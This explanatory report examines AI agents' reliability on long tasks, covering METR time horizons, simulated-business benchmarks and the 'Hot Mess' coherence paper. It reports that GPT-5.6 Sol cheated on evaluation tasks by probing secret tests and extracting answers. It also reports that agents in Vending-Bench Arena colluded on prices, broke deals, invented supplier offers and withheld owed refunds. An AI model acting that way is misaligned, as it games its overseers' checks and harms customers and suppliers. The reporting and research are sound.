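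The estimate for GPT-5.6 Sol depends heavily on a few long tasks. METR's June 2026 evaluation found that Sol cheated more often than any other public model METR had tested with the same basic harness. In one task, it hid code in its trial submissions to find out what the secret tests contained. In another, it extracted source code that revealed the expected answer. METR normally counts cheating as failure, which gives an estimate of 11.3 hours. Discarding those attempts instead leaves several of the most informative long tasks with no data, which raises the upper end of the interval to 11,400 hours, or nearly six years of full-time work.

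METR doesn't consider any of the three figures robust. For someone deciding what to delegate, 11.3 hours is the most useful, because an employer who asks for working software gains nothing from a program that passes the tests only by cheating. But that figure may understate what Sol could have done if it had tried to solve the tasks honestly.

METR has since changed what it tests. In September 2026, it tried Claude Opus 5.5 on just five tasks, one of them a constrained version of a competition to train a small language model quickly. On November 20 it published a larger update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), with tasks that would take people far longer than those in the old suite. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026), citing The Information, reports that recent models such as GPT-6 Astra can finish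 tasks that take a person about a working week, and that the length of task models can finish doubles roughly every 3.6 months. This account is second-hand, but it fits the older figures, since 12 hours in February, doubling every 3.6 months, would reach 46 hours by September, when Astra came out.

### Does an agent fail at a constant rate?

The philosopher Toby Ord, in *Is There a Half-Life for the Success Rates of AI Agents?* (2025), proposed a simple explanation for METR's data. Perhaps an agent has the same chance of failing in every minute of a task, measured in human time, however far it has already got. Its chance of success would then decay as a radioactive substance does:

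$$S(t) = 2^{-t/h}$$

Each extra stretch of length $h$ halves the chance of success, so $h$ is again the 50% horizon. To find the 80% horizon, we set $S(t)$ to 0.8:

$$t_{80} = h\,\log_2\!\left(\frac{1}{0.8}\right) \approx 0.32\,h$$

Anyone can check this prediction against the 80% horizons that METR also publishes. Claude Opus 4.5 had a 50% horizon of 289 minutes on the older suite, so its predicted 80% horizon was 93 minutes, but METR reported 27 minutes. *tdko's Shortform* (tdo, 2025) quotes METR's 80% horizons for three older models, and all three are also shorter than predicted.

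| Model (older suite) | 50% horizon (minutes) | Predicted 80% horizon | METR's 80% horizon |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4 | 86 | 28 | 20 |
| o3 | 92 | 30 | 20 |
| GPT-5 | 137 | 44 | 25 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 289 | 93 | 27 |

So these models failed more often on short tasks and less often on long ones than a constant failure rate implies. For tasks four times as long as Claude Opus 4.5's 50% horizon, METR's curve gives the model about a 31% chance of success, while Ord's constant-rate formula gives 6%.

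Some of the misfit arises because METR's curve has only two adjustable numbers. A model that does unexpectedly well on very long tasks therefore gets a flatter curve, which can lower its 80% horizon even if it is no worse at short tasks. METR (2026) acknowledges this limitation. Short tasks also cause problems. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalysed the results of 26 AI systems on METR's 228 tasks and found that tasks of 2 minutes and 30 minutes are almost equally hard for AI. All the 80% horizons in the table fall in that range, where a slight change in a model's success rate can move its 80% horizon a long way. The misfit also seems smaller for Claude Mythos Preview. Its 50% horizon of at least 16 hours predicts an 80% horizon of at least 5 hours, and Naam gives 4 hours in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*.

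But the same pattern appears in data unrelated to METR's curve. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) estimates that in October 2026 agents completed, without help, 46% of its researchers' tasks that would take a person two to four hours. If the failure rate were constant, doubling the length of a task would square the chance of success, giving about 21% for tasks of four to eight hours, but the agents completed 35% of them.

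It is tempting to conclude that an agent becomes less likely to fail the longer it has been working. That could be true, if most misunderstandings cause trouble early on. But the same pattern appears if each task has a constant failure rate and the rates differ. Suppose 30% of tasks are of a kind the model is bad at, with a half-life of 20 minutes, and the other 70% have a half-life of 10 hours. Then its average success is

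$$0.3 \times 2^{-27/20} + 0.7 \times 2^{-27/600} \approx 0.80$$

on 27-minute tasks, and a similar sum gives 0.50 on 289-minute tasks. These are almost exactly the horizons of Claude Opus 4.5, although nothing about the agent changes during a task. There is good reason to believe that tasks differ this much. On tasks of 90 minutes to three hours, GPT-5 always succeeded on about a third, always failed on another third, and had mixed results only on the rest. An owner would therefore gain more from finding out which jobs the agent is bad at than from cutting every job into shorter pieces.

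The shape of the curve matters most to anyone who needs high reliability. If a model had a 50% horizon of 40 hours and a constant failure rate, its 99% horizon would be 35 minutes. If we replace $t/h$ in Ord's formula with $\sqrt{t/h}$, which roughly matches Claude Opus 4.5's two horizons, the 99% horizon falls to 30 seconds. METR can't say which figure is nearer the truth. It estimates that measuring 99% reliability would take about 300 very different tasks at each length, with far fewer than 1% of them faulty. Marcus, in *Misplaced panic over AI progress*, objects that a graph based on 50% success shows nothing about reliable performance. He is largely right, although the 80% horizons have also grown quickly.

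People also fail more often on longer tasks. Ord noted that their success rate in METR's data seems to fall more slowly with task length than a constant failure rate would predict, and suggested that people may be better at correcting earlier mistakes. That would be an important difference, but the evidence is thin. METR's paid professionals often failed for reasons unrelated to the task's difficulty, so their failures don't reliably measure ability. Agents' success rate also falls more slowly than a constant failure rate would predict, so agents and people may differ only in degree.

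### When the model already has the plan

An agent that fails a long task may have planned badly, lacked knowledge or carried out a good plan badly. Sinha and colleagues designed a test that measures only how well a model carries out a plan. They gave a model a list that paired common five-letter words with numbers. On each turn they named some of the words, and the model had to look up their numbers and add them to a running total. A child could do this with pencil and paper, because the instructions supply all the knowledge and planning.

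Nearly all the models got the first turn right. But without written reasoning, even Qwen3 32B, the best of the main group, had the total wrong more than half the time within 15 turns. Larger models stayed accurate for more turns than smaller ones, even when both were almost perfect on a single turn. The models' accuracy on each step also fell as the task went on, whereas the formula $p^n$ treats it as constant.

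Part of that decline comes from the growing amount of text in the input. To find out whether the models' own mistakes also played a part, Sinha and colleagues rewrote the record of earlier turns so that either all the previous answers were correct or a chosen share of them were wrong. The more errors the record contained, the less accurate the model was on turn 100. They call this self-conditioning. It makes sense for a system that learned to continue text, because a page of bad arithmetic usually continues with more bad arithmetic. Making the models bigger didn't remove the effect.

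In this test, when Qwen3 models wrote out their reasoning before each answer, their accuracy on turn 100 stayed about the same however many errors the record contained. This may be because the models worked out each answer afresh instead of following the pattern of their earlier ones. Reasoning also let models carry out many more steps within one turn. GPT-5 completed more than 1,000, and Claude Sonnet 4 completed 432.

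Leading models now routinely reason before they answer, so they probably no longer have this weakness in its simple form. The evidence is indirect, since it comes from 2025 models adding up numbers. A wrong total is also easy to recompute from the list, whereas reasoning helps less when an agent's own notes are wrong, because it may have no other record to check.

### Tidy tasks and real work

In *Against the METR graph*, Witkin argues that METR's tasks are too unlike real work to tell us much. A program scores every task, which leaves little room for judgement. No task involves other people or competing agents, and mistakes have serious consequences in very few of them. The candle shop differs from METR's tasks in nearly all these ways. Its customers change their minds, its staff come late, and a bad stock order costs money. Witkin also objects that METR's figures for how long people take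 to do the tasks come from a small and biased sample.

METR accepts much of this criticism. The agents it tested did worse on messier tasks, and their success rate dropped substantially when METR judged the whole result instead of relying on automatic tests. METR also found that time horizons for visual computer use were 40 to 100 times shorter than for software tasks, partly because the models were poor at processing images.

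Another problem is that METR timed professionals who were new to each task. A two-hour task is one that a new hire or freelancer could do in two hours, and someone who already knew the code would often be much faster. Naam puts the difference at up to tenfold. By that estimate, a task that METR rates at a working week could take the person who normally does the job as little as half a day.

METR's best reply is that the trend matters more than any single figure. If every horizon were ten times too long, the models would be 3.3 doublings behind where they seem to be, or about a year at the latest rate. In *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, ErnestScribbler (2026) reworked the human times in several ways and found that the doubling time never changed by more than 10%. The horizons themselves were less certain, since a consistent error as large as the typical difference between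 two people would multiply or divide them by 2.3. Counting people's failed attempts, which METR leaves out, made the horizons 28–47% longer, so not every flaw in the method overstates what the models can do. The doubling time could also be wrong if METR gave its hardest tasks to its strongest people, a possible bias that remains untested.

If tasks of 2 and 30 minutes are almost equally hard for AI, as Fithian's result suggests, a model needs only a small improvement to get from one to the other. GPT-4's horizon was under four minutes and Claude Sonnet 3.7's was an hour, so some of the rapid growth between them came from crossing this range. That can't explain the growth since then, from one hour to 12 hours and beyond.

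According to OpenAI's figures, its agents completed slightly under half of real two-to-four-hour tasks in October, so their 50% horizon on real work was probably between two and three hours. At the time, the best models could reportedly handle METR tasks that take a working week, which is more than ten times as long. Naam estimates that the 80% horizon on real work was about 9 minutes at Google and 16 minutes at OpenAI, after raising OpenAI's figure to allow for vague requests and broken tools. Estimates based on METR's benchmark are 41 times longer for Google and 33 times longer for OpenAI.

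He also argues that the gap is widening, because OpenAI's 80% horizon grew much more slowly from June to October than the forecasts implied. The success rates on longer tasks don't support this as clearly. In March, OpenAI's agents completed 23% of two-to-four-hour tasks and 13% of four-to-eight-hour tasks. By October they completed 35% of the four-to-eight-hour tasks, a higher rate than they had managed in March on tasks half as long. Fitting METR's kind of curve to the March and October success rates gives between 1.5 and 2.3 doublings in seven months, or one every three to five months, which is about as fast as on the benchmark. This estimate is rough, and researchers may have changed which tasks they gave to agents. But it suggests that models are improving quickly on real work from a much lower starting point, though they still fail the simplest tasks too often for people to stop checking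 their work.

Success rates also vary widely between kinds of work. OpenAI's agents succeeded on 79% of tasks that involved monitoring a training run but only 25% of those that involved writing code to run finished models.

Work that no program can score is still harder for language models. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) describes some tasks of this kind from METR's November update. In one, models designed new tests of AI systems, and METR's staff considered none of them useful. In another, models rated philosophical arguments and did worse than people. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) gave six models tasks from the everyday work of Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks progress in AI. None met the standard Epoch expects of an employee, not even the two that rank highest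 on its own index of AI capabilities.

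## What goes wrong when a model runs a business for a simulated year?

In early 2025, a language model running a simulated vending machine could misread one delivery date and never sell anything again. The best models of late 2026 trade steadily through a simulated year and make a profit. But in the one comparison with several human players, the best model finished with about a quarter as much money as people who had never run an online shop. Many of the models did less and less as the year went on, and some failed to act on results that arrived late. In other tests, models lied to suppliers or held back refunds, which is a different problem from incoherence because an agent can carry out a dishonest plan very consistently.

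### One misread delivery

Most long tasks are also difficult, so a failure doesn't show whether the model lost track of the task or lacked a skill. *Vending-Bench* (Backlund and Petersson, 2025) tries to separate the two by making every step easy and the run very long. The agent starts with $500, pays $2 a day for its vending machine and has to keep 12 slots stocked. It can search the web, exchange emails with suppliers and check its stock and balance. A second agent, standing in for a person on site, fills the machine, sets prices and collects the cash. GPT-4o writes the suppliers' replies, and a formula determines how many customers buy at each price.

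A run lasts up to 2,000 messages and uses about 25 million tokens. At each step the model sees only the latest 30,000 tokens, but it has a scratchpad and two databases for anything older. Over five runs, Claude 3.5 Sonnet averaged $2,218 in final cash and inventory, and o3-mini averaged $907. One person, who knew nothing about the task beforehand, played for five hours and finished with $844. But in its worst run, Sonnet sold nothing and finished with $476.

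Most failed runs went wrong in the same way. A supplier's email gave an expected delivery date, and on that morning the agent assumed the goods had arrived and told the second agent to restock the machine. The second agent reported an error because the goods weren't due until later that day. A person would have checked again in the afternoon. In Sonnet's worst run, the agent tried to contact a support team that didn't exist, declared the business closed and then reported the continuing $2 fee to the FBI as a crime. In o3-mini's worst run, after a similar mistake, the model began describing its tool requests in ordinary sentences, which the software couldn't carry out, and it made no valid request in about the last 1,300 messages. A few runs recovered. In one, Gemini 2.0 Flash eventually noticed the date on an old email, worked out that its products had arrived and started selling again.

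Backlund and Petersson found no clear link between an agent's breakdown and its context window filling up, which is when it starts to lose its earliest messages. Across nine models, the correlation between the average day on which sales stopped and the average day on which the window filled up was only 0.167. Without Gemini 2.0 Pro, which stopped selling 86 days before its window would have filled, the correlation is 0.81. But even a high correlation wouldn't show that full windows cause breakdowns, because an agent that writes little each day takes more days both to fill its window and to break down.

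The individual results are better evidence for their conclusion. Sonnet kept selling for an average of 51 days after its window was full, and GPT-4o mini did worse with a larger window than with a smaller one. The breakdowns usually began with a false belief about a delivery, which the agent built on instead of checking. This resembles the self-conditioning that Sinha and colleagues found in long sums, where a record full of errors led to more errors.

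### A full year with hostile suppliers

Andon Labs' *Vending-Bench 2* extends the run to a full year, or 3,000 to 6,000 messages, and counts only the money in the bank at the end. Some suppliers now quote absurd prices or change the deal after the agent has agreed to it, and even honest ones have to be bargained down. Deliveries arrive late, reliable suppliers go out of business and customers demand refunds. The agent also has better tools for notes and reminders. In late September 2026, these were the average results over five or six runs, including three new models from Andon Labs' *Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Sol and Grok 4.7 on Vending-Bench* (2026):

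| Model | Average final balance |
|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | $15,515 |
| GPT-6 Sol | $14,428 |
| Claude Opus 5 | $11,182 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | $10,937 |
| Grok 4.7 | $10,537 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | $9,619 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | $9,235 |

Neighbouring models are hard to rank because Andon Labs gives margins of about $1,000 to $2,000 either way, but the trend is much clearer. In February, Futurism reported just over $8,000 for Claude Opus 4.6 and just under $5,500 for Gemini 3 Pro. Astra's margin is only $1,074, so it's very unlikely that any of its runs collapsed as Sonnet's did in 2025. According to Andon Labs, the leading models use their tools at a steady rate all year and are good at finding low prices. Much of the difference between the leaders therefore now comes from how well they buy.

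The leaderboard has no human score for comparison. Epoch AI writes that a strong human strategy could reach roughly $63,000, so even the top models achieve only a small fraction of skilled human performance, but no person earned that amount. Andon Labs calculated that a good strategy could make $206 a day for 302 days, which presumably leaves two months for finding products and suppliers. Astra's average is $41 a day over the whole year. The gap shows how much better a player could do, but people might also fall well short of $63,000. Andon Labs attributes the gap more to weak analysis than to lost coherence.

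### Three beginners and eight models

*MerchantBench* (Shi, Tao and colleagues, 2026) provides a much better comparison, because people and models ran the same simulated shop. The shop can list up to 50 products at a time from a catalogue of 98,843 real products on 1688, a Chinese wholesale site. It buys each item from a supplier only after a customer orders it. The owner starts with 2,000 yuan in cash and a deposit of 1,000 yuan, has 26 tools and can act twice a day for 365 days.

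The researchers tested eight models three times with each of two kinds of scaffolding, for a total of 48 runs. ReAct is a simple loop with the shop's own tools, while Hermes adds planning, long-term memory and the ability to run code. Three people with no experience of e-commerce also each ran the shop for one simulated year, spread over five real days. So did a simple program, which dropped any product that hadn't sold for a week or had supply problems and chose replacements from a daily market report.

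| Player | Final net assets (yuan) | Orders | Profit per order (yuan) | Decision points used in the least active 30 days |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 217,610 | 9,442 | 23 | 100% |
| Qwen3.7-Max, Hermes | 59,460 | 1,929 | 29 | 22% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, Hermes | 52,930 | 3,251 | 15 | 66% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, ReAct | 40,890 | 996 | 38 | 99% |
| Simple program | 24,480 | 1,605 | 13 | 100% |

Qwen3.7-Max with Hermes did best of the models and reached 27.3% of the human average. The simple program beat six of the 16 combinations of model and scaffolding.

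Qwen made more profit on each order than people did, but people sold nearly five times as much. Both kept almost 50 products on sale, so the difference came mainly from which products they chose. People followed the seasons, and in December and January their average listing was in greater demand than 80% of the catalogue. They also tried more expensive goods once they had the cash, and went back to cheaper ones when those experiments failed. Several models stayed in roughly the same price range all year.

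With ReAct, GPT-5.6 Sol acted at nearly every decision point but still finished with less than a fifth of what people had. The problem seems to be weak business skill, since it made a large profit on each sale but very few sales. Qwen's results look more like lost coherence. Over the year, the share of decision points at which it did anything fell from 62% to 37% with Hermes and from 68% to 23% with ReAct. With ReAct, checks for supplier problems also made up a growing share of its remaining activity, and it made few attempts to find new products. In one run, Kimi K2.6 concluded on day 104 that the shop couldn't recover, then did nothing at 355 of the remaining 523 decision points, although it could still have traded.

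Memory sometimes made things worse. On day 282 of one run, Qwen3.7-Max misremembered day 285 as the end of the year and stopped filling empty slots. It noticed the mistake only after day 285 had passed. In another run, Claude Opus 4.8 decided that removing weak products would send more customers to the rest. This was false because each product in the simulation has its own demand. The agent still followed the idea consistently for months and cut its range from 47 products to three, although its own sales should have led it to question the policy.

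Three people are a small sample, and they used a dashboard while the models worked in text. Many of the researchers also work for Alibaba, which owns 1688 and develops the Qwen models. The test came out before Astra, which might have done much better. Still, three beginners would be unlikely to get a nearly fourfold lead by chance.

### When the results arrive late

In MerchantBench, some of the most important results take much longer to appear than the effect of a bad vending machine price, which the owner sees the next day. When a customer orders, the shop pays the supplier at once. The supplier then takes up to 47 hours to dispatch the goods, delivery takes up to 72 hours, and the customer's money arrives up to 168 hours after that. A sale can therefore tie up cash for 12 days, or 16 if the supplier has problems. At about 45 yuan an item, a typical early purchase price, the opening 2,000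 yuan covers only 44 orders before any customer's money arrives. A popular product can use up all the cash, and the shop then pays a fine for each order it can't afford to fill.

Refunds and bad reviews also arrive days later, when the agent may have made 20 more rounds of decisions. The damage then spreads to every product through the shop's rating:

$$R = \frac{20 \times 4 + \sum_j 2^{-a_j/30}\, v_j u_j}{20 + \sum_j 2^{-a_j/30}\, v_j}$$

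Here $u_j$ is the score for order $j$, $v_j$ is how much the order counts and $a_j$ is its age in days. A new shop starts with a rating of 4. A normal sale scores 4.5 and counts once, while a bad review scores 1 and counts twice. One bad review in a new shop lowers the rating to $(80+2)/22$, or 3.73. This is below the threshold of 3.8, so demand for every product falls by a fifth. An agent that looks only at falling sales might cut all its prices or replace its best products, even though the cause was one faulty item it had listed the week before.

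The damage is easy to repair if the agent finds the cause. Three normal sales would bring the rating back above 3.8. In one run, GPT-5.6 Sol lowered the prices of reliable products to get more successful orders. It and Kimi K2.6 also traced bad results to the product responsible and replaced it. Qwen3.7-Plus kept a risky product to observe it for longer, and DeepSeek-V4-Pro left its listings unchanged after refunds. People described a more complete response, removing the faulty product and searching for a similar one to keep the customers who wanted it.

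Late results are even harder to use when the agent's record of the original decision has gone. In *YC-Bench*, He, Jain and colleagues (2026) have the agent run a start-up with $200,000. The agent chooses contracts and assigns staff, but sees only its last 20 turns and a scratchpad. About a third of the contracts come from clients who secretly increase the work once the agent has accepted, which makes the deadline almost impossible to meet. Nothing identifies these clients except the pattern of failures. Each missed deadline costs 35% of the promised fee, so an agent that chose at random and completed every honest contract would keep only

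$$0.68 - 0.32 \times 0.35 \approx 0.57$$

of the advertised fees, before paying its staff. An agent that listed the clients to avoid could keep nearly all of them.

In two thirds of the runs, the model never recorded a client to avoid. Half of the 12 models accepted bad contracts more often than random choice would, probably because these contracts offered high fees. Bad clients accounted for 47% of the bankruptcies. Use of the scratchpad was the strongest predictor of success. This doesn't prove that notes caused the success, because stronger models may both take better notes and make better decisions. But an agent in this test has no other way to remember a client for more than 20 turns.

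Models can also fail to improve when the feedback is quick. *E-Commerce Bench* (Fan, Shen and colleagues, 2026) examined 8,647 repeat purchases of the same item from the same honest supplier. The suppliers' bargaining followed fixed rules, and a language model only put their decisions into words, so a lucky reply couldn't explain a better price. Sixteen of the 18 models showed no clear sign of paying less as the year went on. Each agent could keep 20 lasting notes, enough to record the last price of its most important goods. The best learner was Qwen3.8-Max-Preview, a model from the team that built the test, so an independent check would be useful.

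GPT-5.6 Sol earned the most in that test, turning 100,000 yuan into about 1.43 million, but it ranked 16th of 18 at avoiding fraud. Claude Opus 4.7 was the best at both bargaining and avoiding fraud but made only an average profit. An agent can evidently lose money to fraudsters and still do well if the rest of its business grows fast enough. A shop with thinner margins might not survive the same losses. Four of the 18 models went bankrupt in some of their runs.

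### How the real shop differed

In Project Vend, Anthropic and Andon Labs' real office shop, customers could talk the agent into things, unlike in the original Vending-Bench, where a formula decided what customers bought. The Project Vend agent brought back staff discounts it had agreed to drop, which was a lapse in coherence. It also showed poor business sense by charging for a drink that staff could get free nearby, but neither mistake stopped it from trading.

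By August 2025, Andon Labs had seven vending machines in the offices of AI companies and related firms. Andon Labs' *Safety Report August 2025* (2025) describes how the agents chose the stock, prices and suppliers and took customers' requests on Slack, a workplace chat service. The agents could pay Andon Labs to do the physical work. The company used its experience with these real machines to design Vending-Bench 2, including the late deliveries and demands for refunds.

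Loss-making weeks largely disappeared in Project Vend's second phase, but newer models were only part of the reason, because the software had improved too. It required the agent to check delivery times before quoting a price, and a check like that could have saved many of the failed runs in the first simulation. Real agents may also have avoided the worst collapses partly because someone was there to correct them, which a simulated year doesn't allow. For example, Andon Labs told Luna, the agent in its street-front shop, to look up its forgotten attendance policy.

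### Coherent but dishonest

Andon Labs also runs a competitive version, Vending-Bench Arena, in which several agents run vending machines at the same location. They can email each other, trade and cooperate, but each gets its own score. In July 2026, Claude Opus 5, GPT-5.6 Sol and Kimi K3 competed on a simulated tourist street in San Francisco. They knew their rivals were AI systems, but human pseudonyms hid which model ran each machine.

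Inc. Russia reports that Sol proposed a minimum price of $2.15 for a bottled drink that cost $1.50 wholesale. Once the others agreed, Sol cut its own price to $2.14, and Opus's water sales fell to zero overnight. When Opus matched that price, Sol complained to the simulated management and asked it to fine or disqualify Opus. The management accepted complaints but never acted on them. Opus proposed or joined price agreements in all six runs. It also made up cheaper offers to pressure suppliers and deliberately ignored customers who were owed refunds. Vending Times' *AI models collude, break deals in simulated vending competition* (2026) counts 11 agreements broken by Opus, two by Sol and one by Kimi.

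Vending Times also gives Opus's balance as $11,182, but that is its score from the version without competitors. TechFeed reports that Sol came first in the Arena with about $7,400, while Opus had about $7,000 and Kimi about $3,200.

An agent that breaks a price agreement as soon as its rivals accept it is still pursuing its goal. The Vending-Bench 2 instructions state that the agent will be judged solely on its bank balance, and not paying a refund leaves that balance higher. A model with a better memory or a longer time horizon would therefore be no less likely to behave this way, and might do it more effectively. A real shop owner would presumably want the agent to obey the law, and agreements between competitors on minimum prices are illegal in most countries.

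This kind of misconduct hasn't faded steadily as the collapses have. Andon Labs' *Opus 4.8 on Vending-Bench* (2026) reported in May that Opus 4.8 joined fewer price agreements than its predecessors and was much more honest, but earned less. Two weeks later, *Fable 5 on Vending-Bench* (2026) called Claude Fable 5 a step back towards the earlier models and described how it found excuses for its behaviour. In September, Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Sol and Grok 4.7 didn't collude, but all three deceived suppliers. Opus 5.5 made up price histories, GPT-6 Sol kept goods it hadn't paid for, and Grok 4.7 hid duplicate shipments under a written policy, which helps an agent act consistently whether or not the policy is honest.

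It isn't clear that dishonest models make more money. In April, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said that GPT-5.5 had beaten Opus 4.7 in the Arena with clean tactics, while Opus lied to suppliers and refused refunds (Blockchain.News, *GPT‑5.5 Beats Claude Opus 4.7 in Andon Labs’ Vending‑Bench Arena*, 2026). Altman was promoting his own company's model, but Andon Labs' later results also show that Opus 5.5 deceived its suppliers and still made less than Opus 5.

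The models might behave better in a real shop. Inc. Russia says the researchers acknowledged that the models knew they were in a simulation, and that the results are closer to anecdotes than to a reliable ranking of the models. Lukas Petersson, who co-founded Andon Labs, doesn't think this is a reason to dismiss the results, because nobody has shown that current models know the difference between a game and real life, as people usually do. The owner of the candle shop couldn't tell from the profits whether the agent was behaving better, because every refund it wrongly withheld would raise them.

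## Are a model's errors consistent or scattered?

If the agent in the candle shop wrongly refuses a refund to every customer who writes about a cracked jar, the owner can spot the pattern and fix it with one instruction. But if it refuses one such customer in ten for no clear reason, she can't tell which decisions to check. A consistent error can do more harm, though, if it comes from a wrong aim, because the agent then works steadily towards something she doesn't want. In tests from 2026, agents that failed a task usually failed it again on a second attempt. But models' errors also became more scattered the longer they reasoned, which some researchers take as a sign that accidents are a more likely danger than the steady pursuit of a wrong goal.

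### Splitting an error in two

Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, gave models the same questions many times and used a standard formula from statistics to separate the two kinds of error:

$$\text{error} = \text{bias}^2 + \text{variance}$$

Bias is the distance between the model's average answer and the right one. Variance is how widely the individual answers scatter around that average. Error-incoherence is the share of the error that comes from variance, with both added up over all the questions:

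$$\text{error-incoherence} = \frac{\sum_i \text{variance}_i}{\sum_i \text{error}_i}$$

It is 0 if the model makes the same mistake every time and close to 1 if nearly all the error is scatter.

For example, suppose the owner asks which of four suppliers is cheapest, and the right answer is A. Write an answer of A as (1, 0, 0, 0), an answer of B as (0, 1, 0, 0) and so on, and measure the error by adding up the squared differences from the right answer. Each wrong answer then has an error of 2. Four models that each answer ten times might produce these results:

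| Answers in ten attempts | Error | Bias² | Variance | Error-incoherence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| B every time | 2.0 | 2.0 | 0 | 0% |
| A four times, B six times | 1.2 | 0.72 | 0.48 | 40% |
| A four times, B, C and D twice each | 1.2 | 0.48 | 0.72 | 60% |
| A nine times, B once | 0.2 | 0.02 | 0.18 | 90% |

In the second row, the average answer is (0.4, 0.6, 0, 0), which gives a squared bias of $0.6^2 + 0.6^2 = 0.72$. The models in the two middle rows are right equally often, but the errors of the one that keeps choosing B may have a single cause that the owner can find, such as an old price list. Error-incoherence measures the make-up of the error, not its size, so the best model can have the highest error-incoherence, as in the last row.

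### Longer reasoning, more scatter

Hägele and colleagues tested Claude Sonnet 4, o3-mini, o4-mini and the Qwen3 family in the summer of 2025. The tasks included multiple-choice questions on science and general knowledge, real software bugs, and questions about the models' own attitudes, for example to being disconnected. For most tasks, they collected at least 30 attempts at each question. In every setting, error-incoherence was higher on questions where a model reasoned for longer or took more actions. When asked one question about disconnection repeatedly, Sonnet 4 gave a different response nearly every time.

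This could simply mean that models think longer about hard questions and then guess. To check, the researchers divided the attempts at each question into a longer half and a shorter half. The two halves were about equally accurate, but the longer one had clearly more scattered errors. *Another short critique of the Anthropic hot mess paper* attributes this to the questions rather than the models. For many questions, a short plausible argument can lead to only one or two of the answers, while a long one can lead to any of them. The experiment can't rule this out. Under either explanation, an unusually long chain of reasoning is a sign to someone supervising an agent that another attempt might end differently.

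When Hägele and colleagues allowed models more reasoning, accuracy improved and, except in Sonnet 4, errors became slightly more consistent. Long reasoning therefore isn't harmful in itself, and they think the extra reasoning probably lets a model correct earlier mistakes.

Averaging several answers helps much more. With o4-mini, the variance fell in inverse proportion to the number of answers averaged, up to 32, while the bias stayed the same. For the model in the third row of the table, averaging eight answers would cut the variance from 0.72 to 0.09 and error-incoherence from 60% to 16%. An agent can do this by making the same decision several times and taking the most common result, but only before it takes an action such as paying a refund.

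### The hot mess theory

The paper's name comes from an essay by Sohl-Dickstein (2023), an AI researcher who later co-wrote the paper. He proposed that greater intelligence generally makes behaviour less coherent. People, he argued, are apparently the smartest creatures on the planet, yet they are a "hot mess" of inconsistent and changing goals. He was objecting to a familiar argument about AI risk, in which a very intelligent machine pursues one goal so single-mindedly that it harms people along the way.

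To test this, he recruited 14 people he knew, all with research experience in neuroscience, machine learning or both. Four people listed 60 animals and other organisms, well-known people, organisations and AI models. Five then ranked the whole list by intelligence, and six ranked it by coherence, which he described as how well a single fixed set of goals explains what something does. Nobody did both rankings, and he didn't tell them his hypothesis. Among living creatures, organisations and AI models alike, those ranked as more intelligent tended to be ranked as less coherent.

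The survey measured opinions rather than behaviour. The rankers largely agreed about intelligence but disagreed so much about coherence that they may have been judging different things. Sohl-Dickstein himself noted that an intelligent animal might look incoherent only because people can't follow its plans.

Others doubted the result would be reassuring even if it were right. One reader of the essay *The hot mess theory of AI misalignment* thought its reasoning depended on the idea that only a more coherent agent can harm a weaker one. But Google is arguably less coherent than it was with ten employees, and it is far more powerful. *Notes on the hot mess theory of AI misalignment* suggests asking how much a system influences its surroundings, rather than how coherent it is.

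### Do larger models make more consistent mistakes?

If the theory held for language models, larger models would make more scattered errors. Hägele and colleagues compared Qwen3 models with up to 32 billion weights on general-knowledge questions, which they grouped by difficulty. The larger models made fewer errors in every group. On easy questions, their errors were also more consistent, contrary to the theory. On the hardest questions, the larger models' errors were somewhat more scattered, but the trend was noisy.

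RobertM, in *Anthropic's "Hot Mess" paper overstates its case*, points to similar results for Google's Gemma 3 models, which range from 1 to 27 billion weights. The larger models' errors were more consistent in four of the five groups of questions and slightly less consistent in the hardest group. He accuses Hägele and colleagues of emphasising the settings that suited their theory. In a revised blog post, they call the relationship between intelligence and error-incoherence "inconsistent", which is a fair description.

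The clearest evidence for the theory comes from an artificial task. Hägele and colleagues trained small networks of different sizes to imitate an optimiser, a program that moves step by step towards the lowest point of a mathematical function. In the larger networks, bias fell much faster than variance, so a larger share of the remaining error was scatter. They conclude that the networks learned the right target sooner than they learned to move towards it consistently.

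RobertM replies that the small networks missed the target because they lacked ability, not because they were pursuing a different goal. Sohl-Dickstein answers that trends in small systems often continue in large ones, and that he trusts such measurements more than thought experiments. His preference for measurement is reasonable, but all the training examples showed the same goal, so the experiment provides little evidence about what happens when a network could learn the wrong goal.

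### Does the measure say anything about goals?

RobertM imagines a model with a variance of 0.001 and a bias of 0.000001. Nearly all its error is scatter, so it counts as almost completely incoherent by this measure, although it is hardly ever wrong. He sees no reason to rule out that such a model would pursue goals contrary to his own. Sohl-Dickstein thinks it would be much safer than a model whose errors were mostly bias, because any unwanted goal it pursued would change from one run to the next.

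That reply works only for errors that show up in the test. RobertM worries about a model that hides its aims while researchers are watching. Sohl-Dickstein says such a model would count as biased, because it would consistently bring about an outcome that nobody wanted. RobertM has the better argument on this point, because the model would bring about that outcome only after the test, and during the test its few errors could look as harmless and scattered as any other model's.

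The measure may still provide a little evidence about goals. One commenter argues that a capable model with the wrong goal should fail in the same way each time, because it has no reason to choose at random. Scattered failures are therefore more likely to come from confusion than from a different goal. The same commenter calls the result extremely weak evidence about much more capable AI. Another points out that random choice is sometimes the best strategy, as in many games, so skilled play could score as incoherent. This isn't a problem for questions with one right answer, but it limits how far the method can extend to open-ended work.

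In the discussion of *Anthropic's "Hot Mess" paper overstates its case*, one of the paper's authors conceded that the word "coherence" had confused readers and that some of the claims about alignment went too far, and suggested "cross-sample error-consistency" as a better name. The measure doesn't show whether the errors within a single run are consistent with each other, which may matter more in long jobs. For example, an agent running a simulated shop can base months of decisions on one false belief, and a fresh run might start from a different one. The errors would then look scattered across runs even though they were very consistent within each run.

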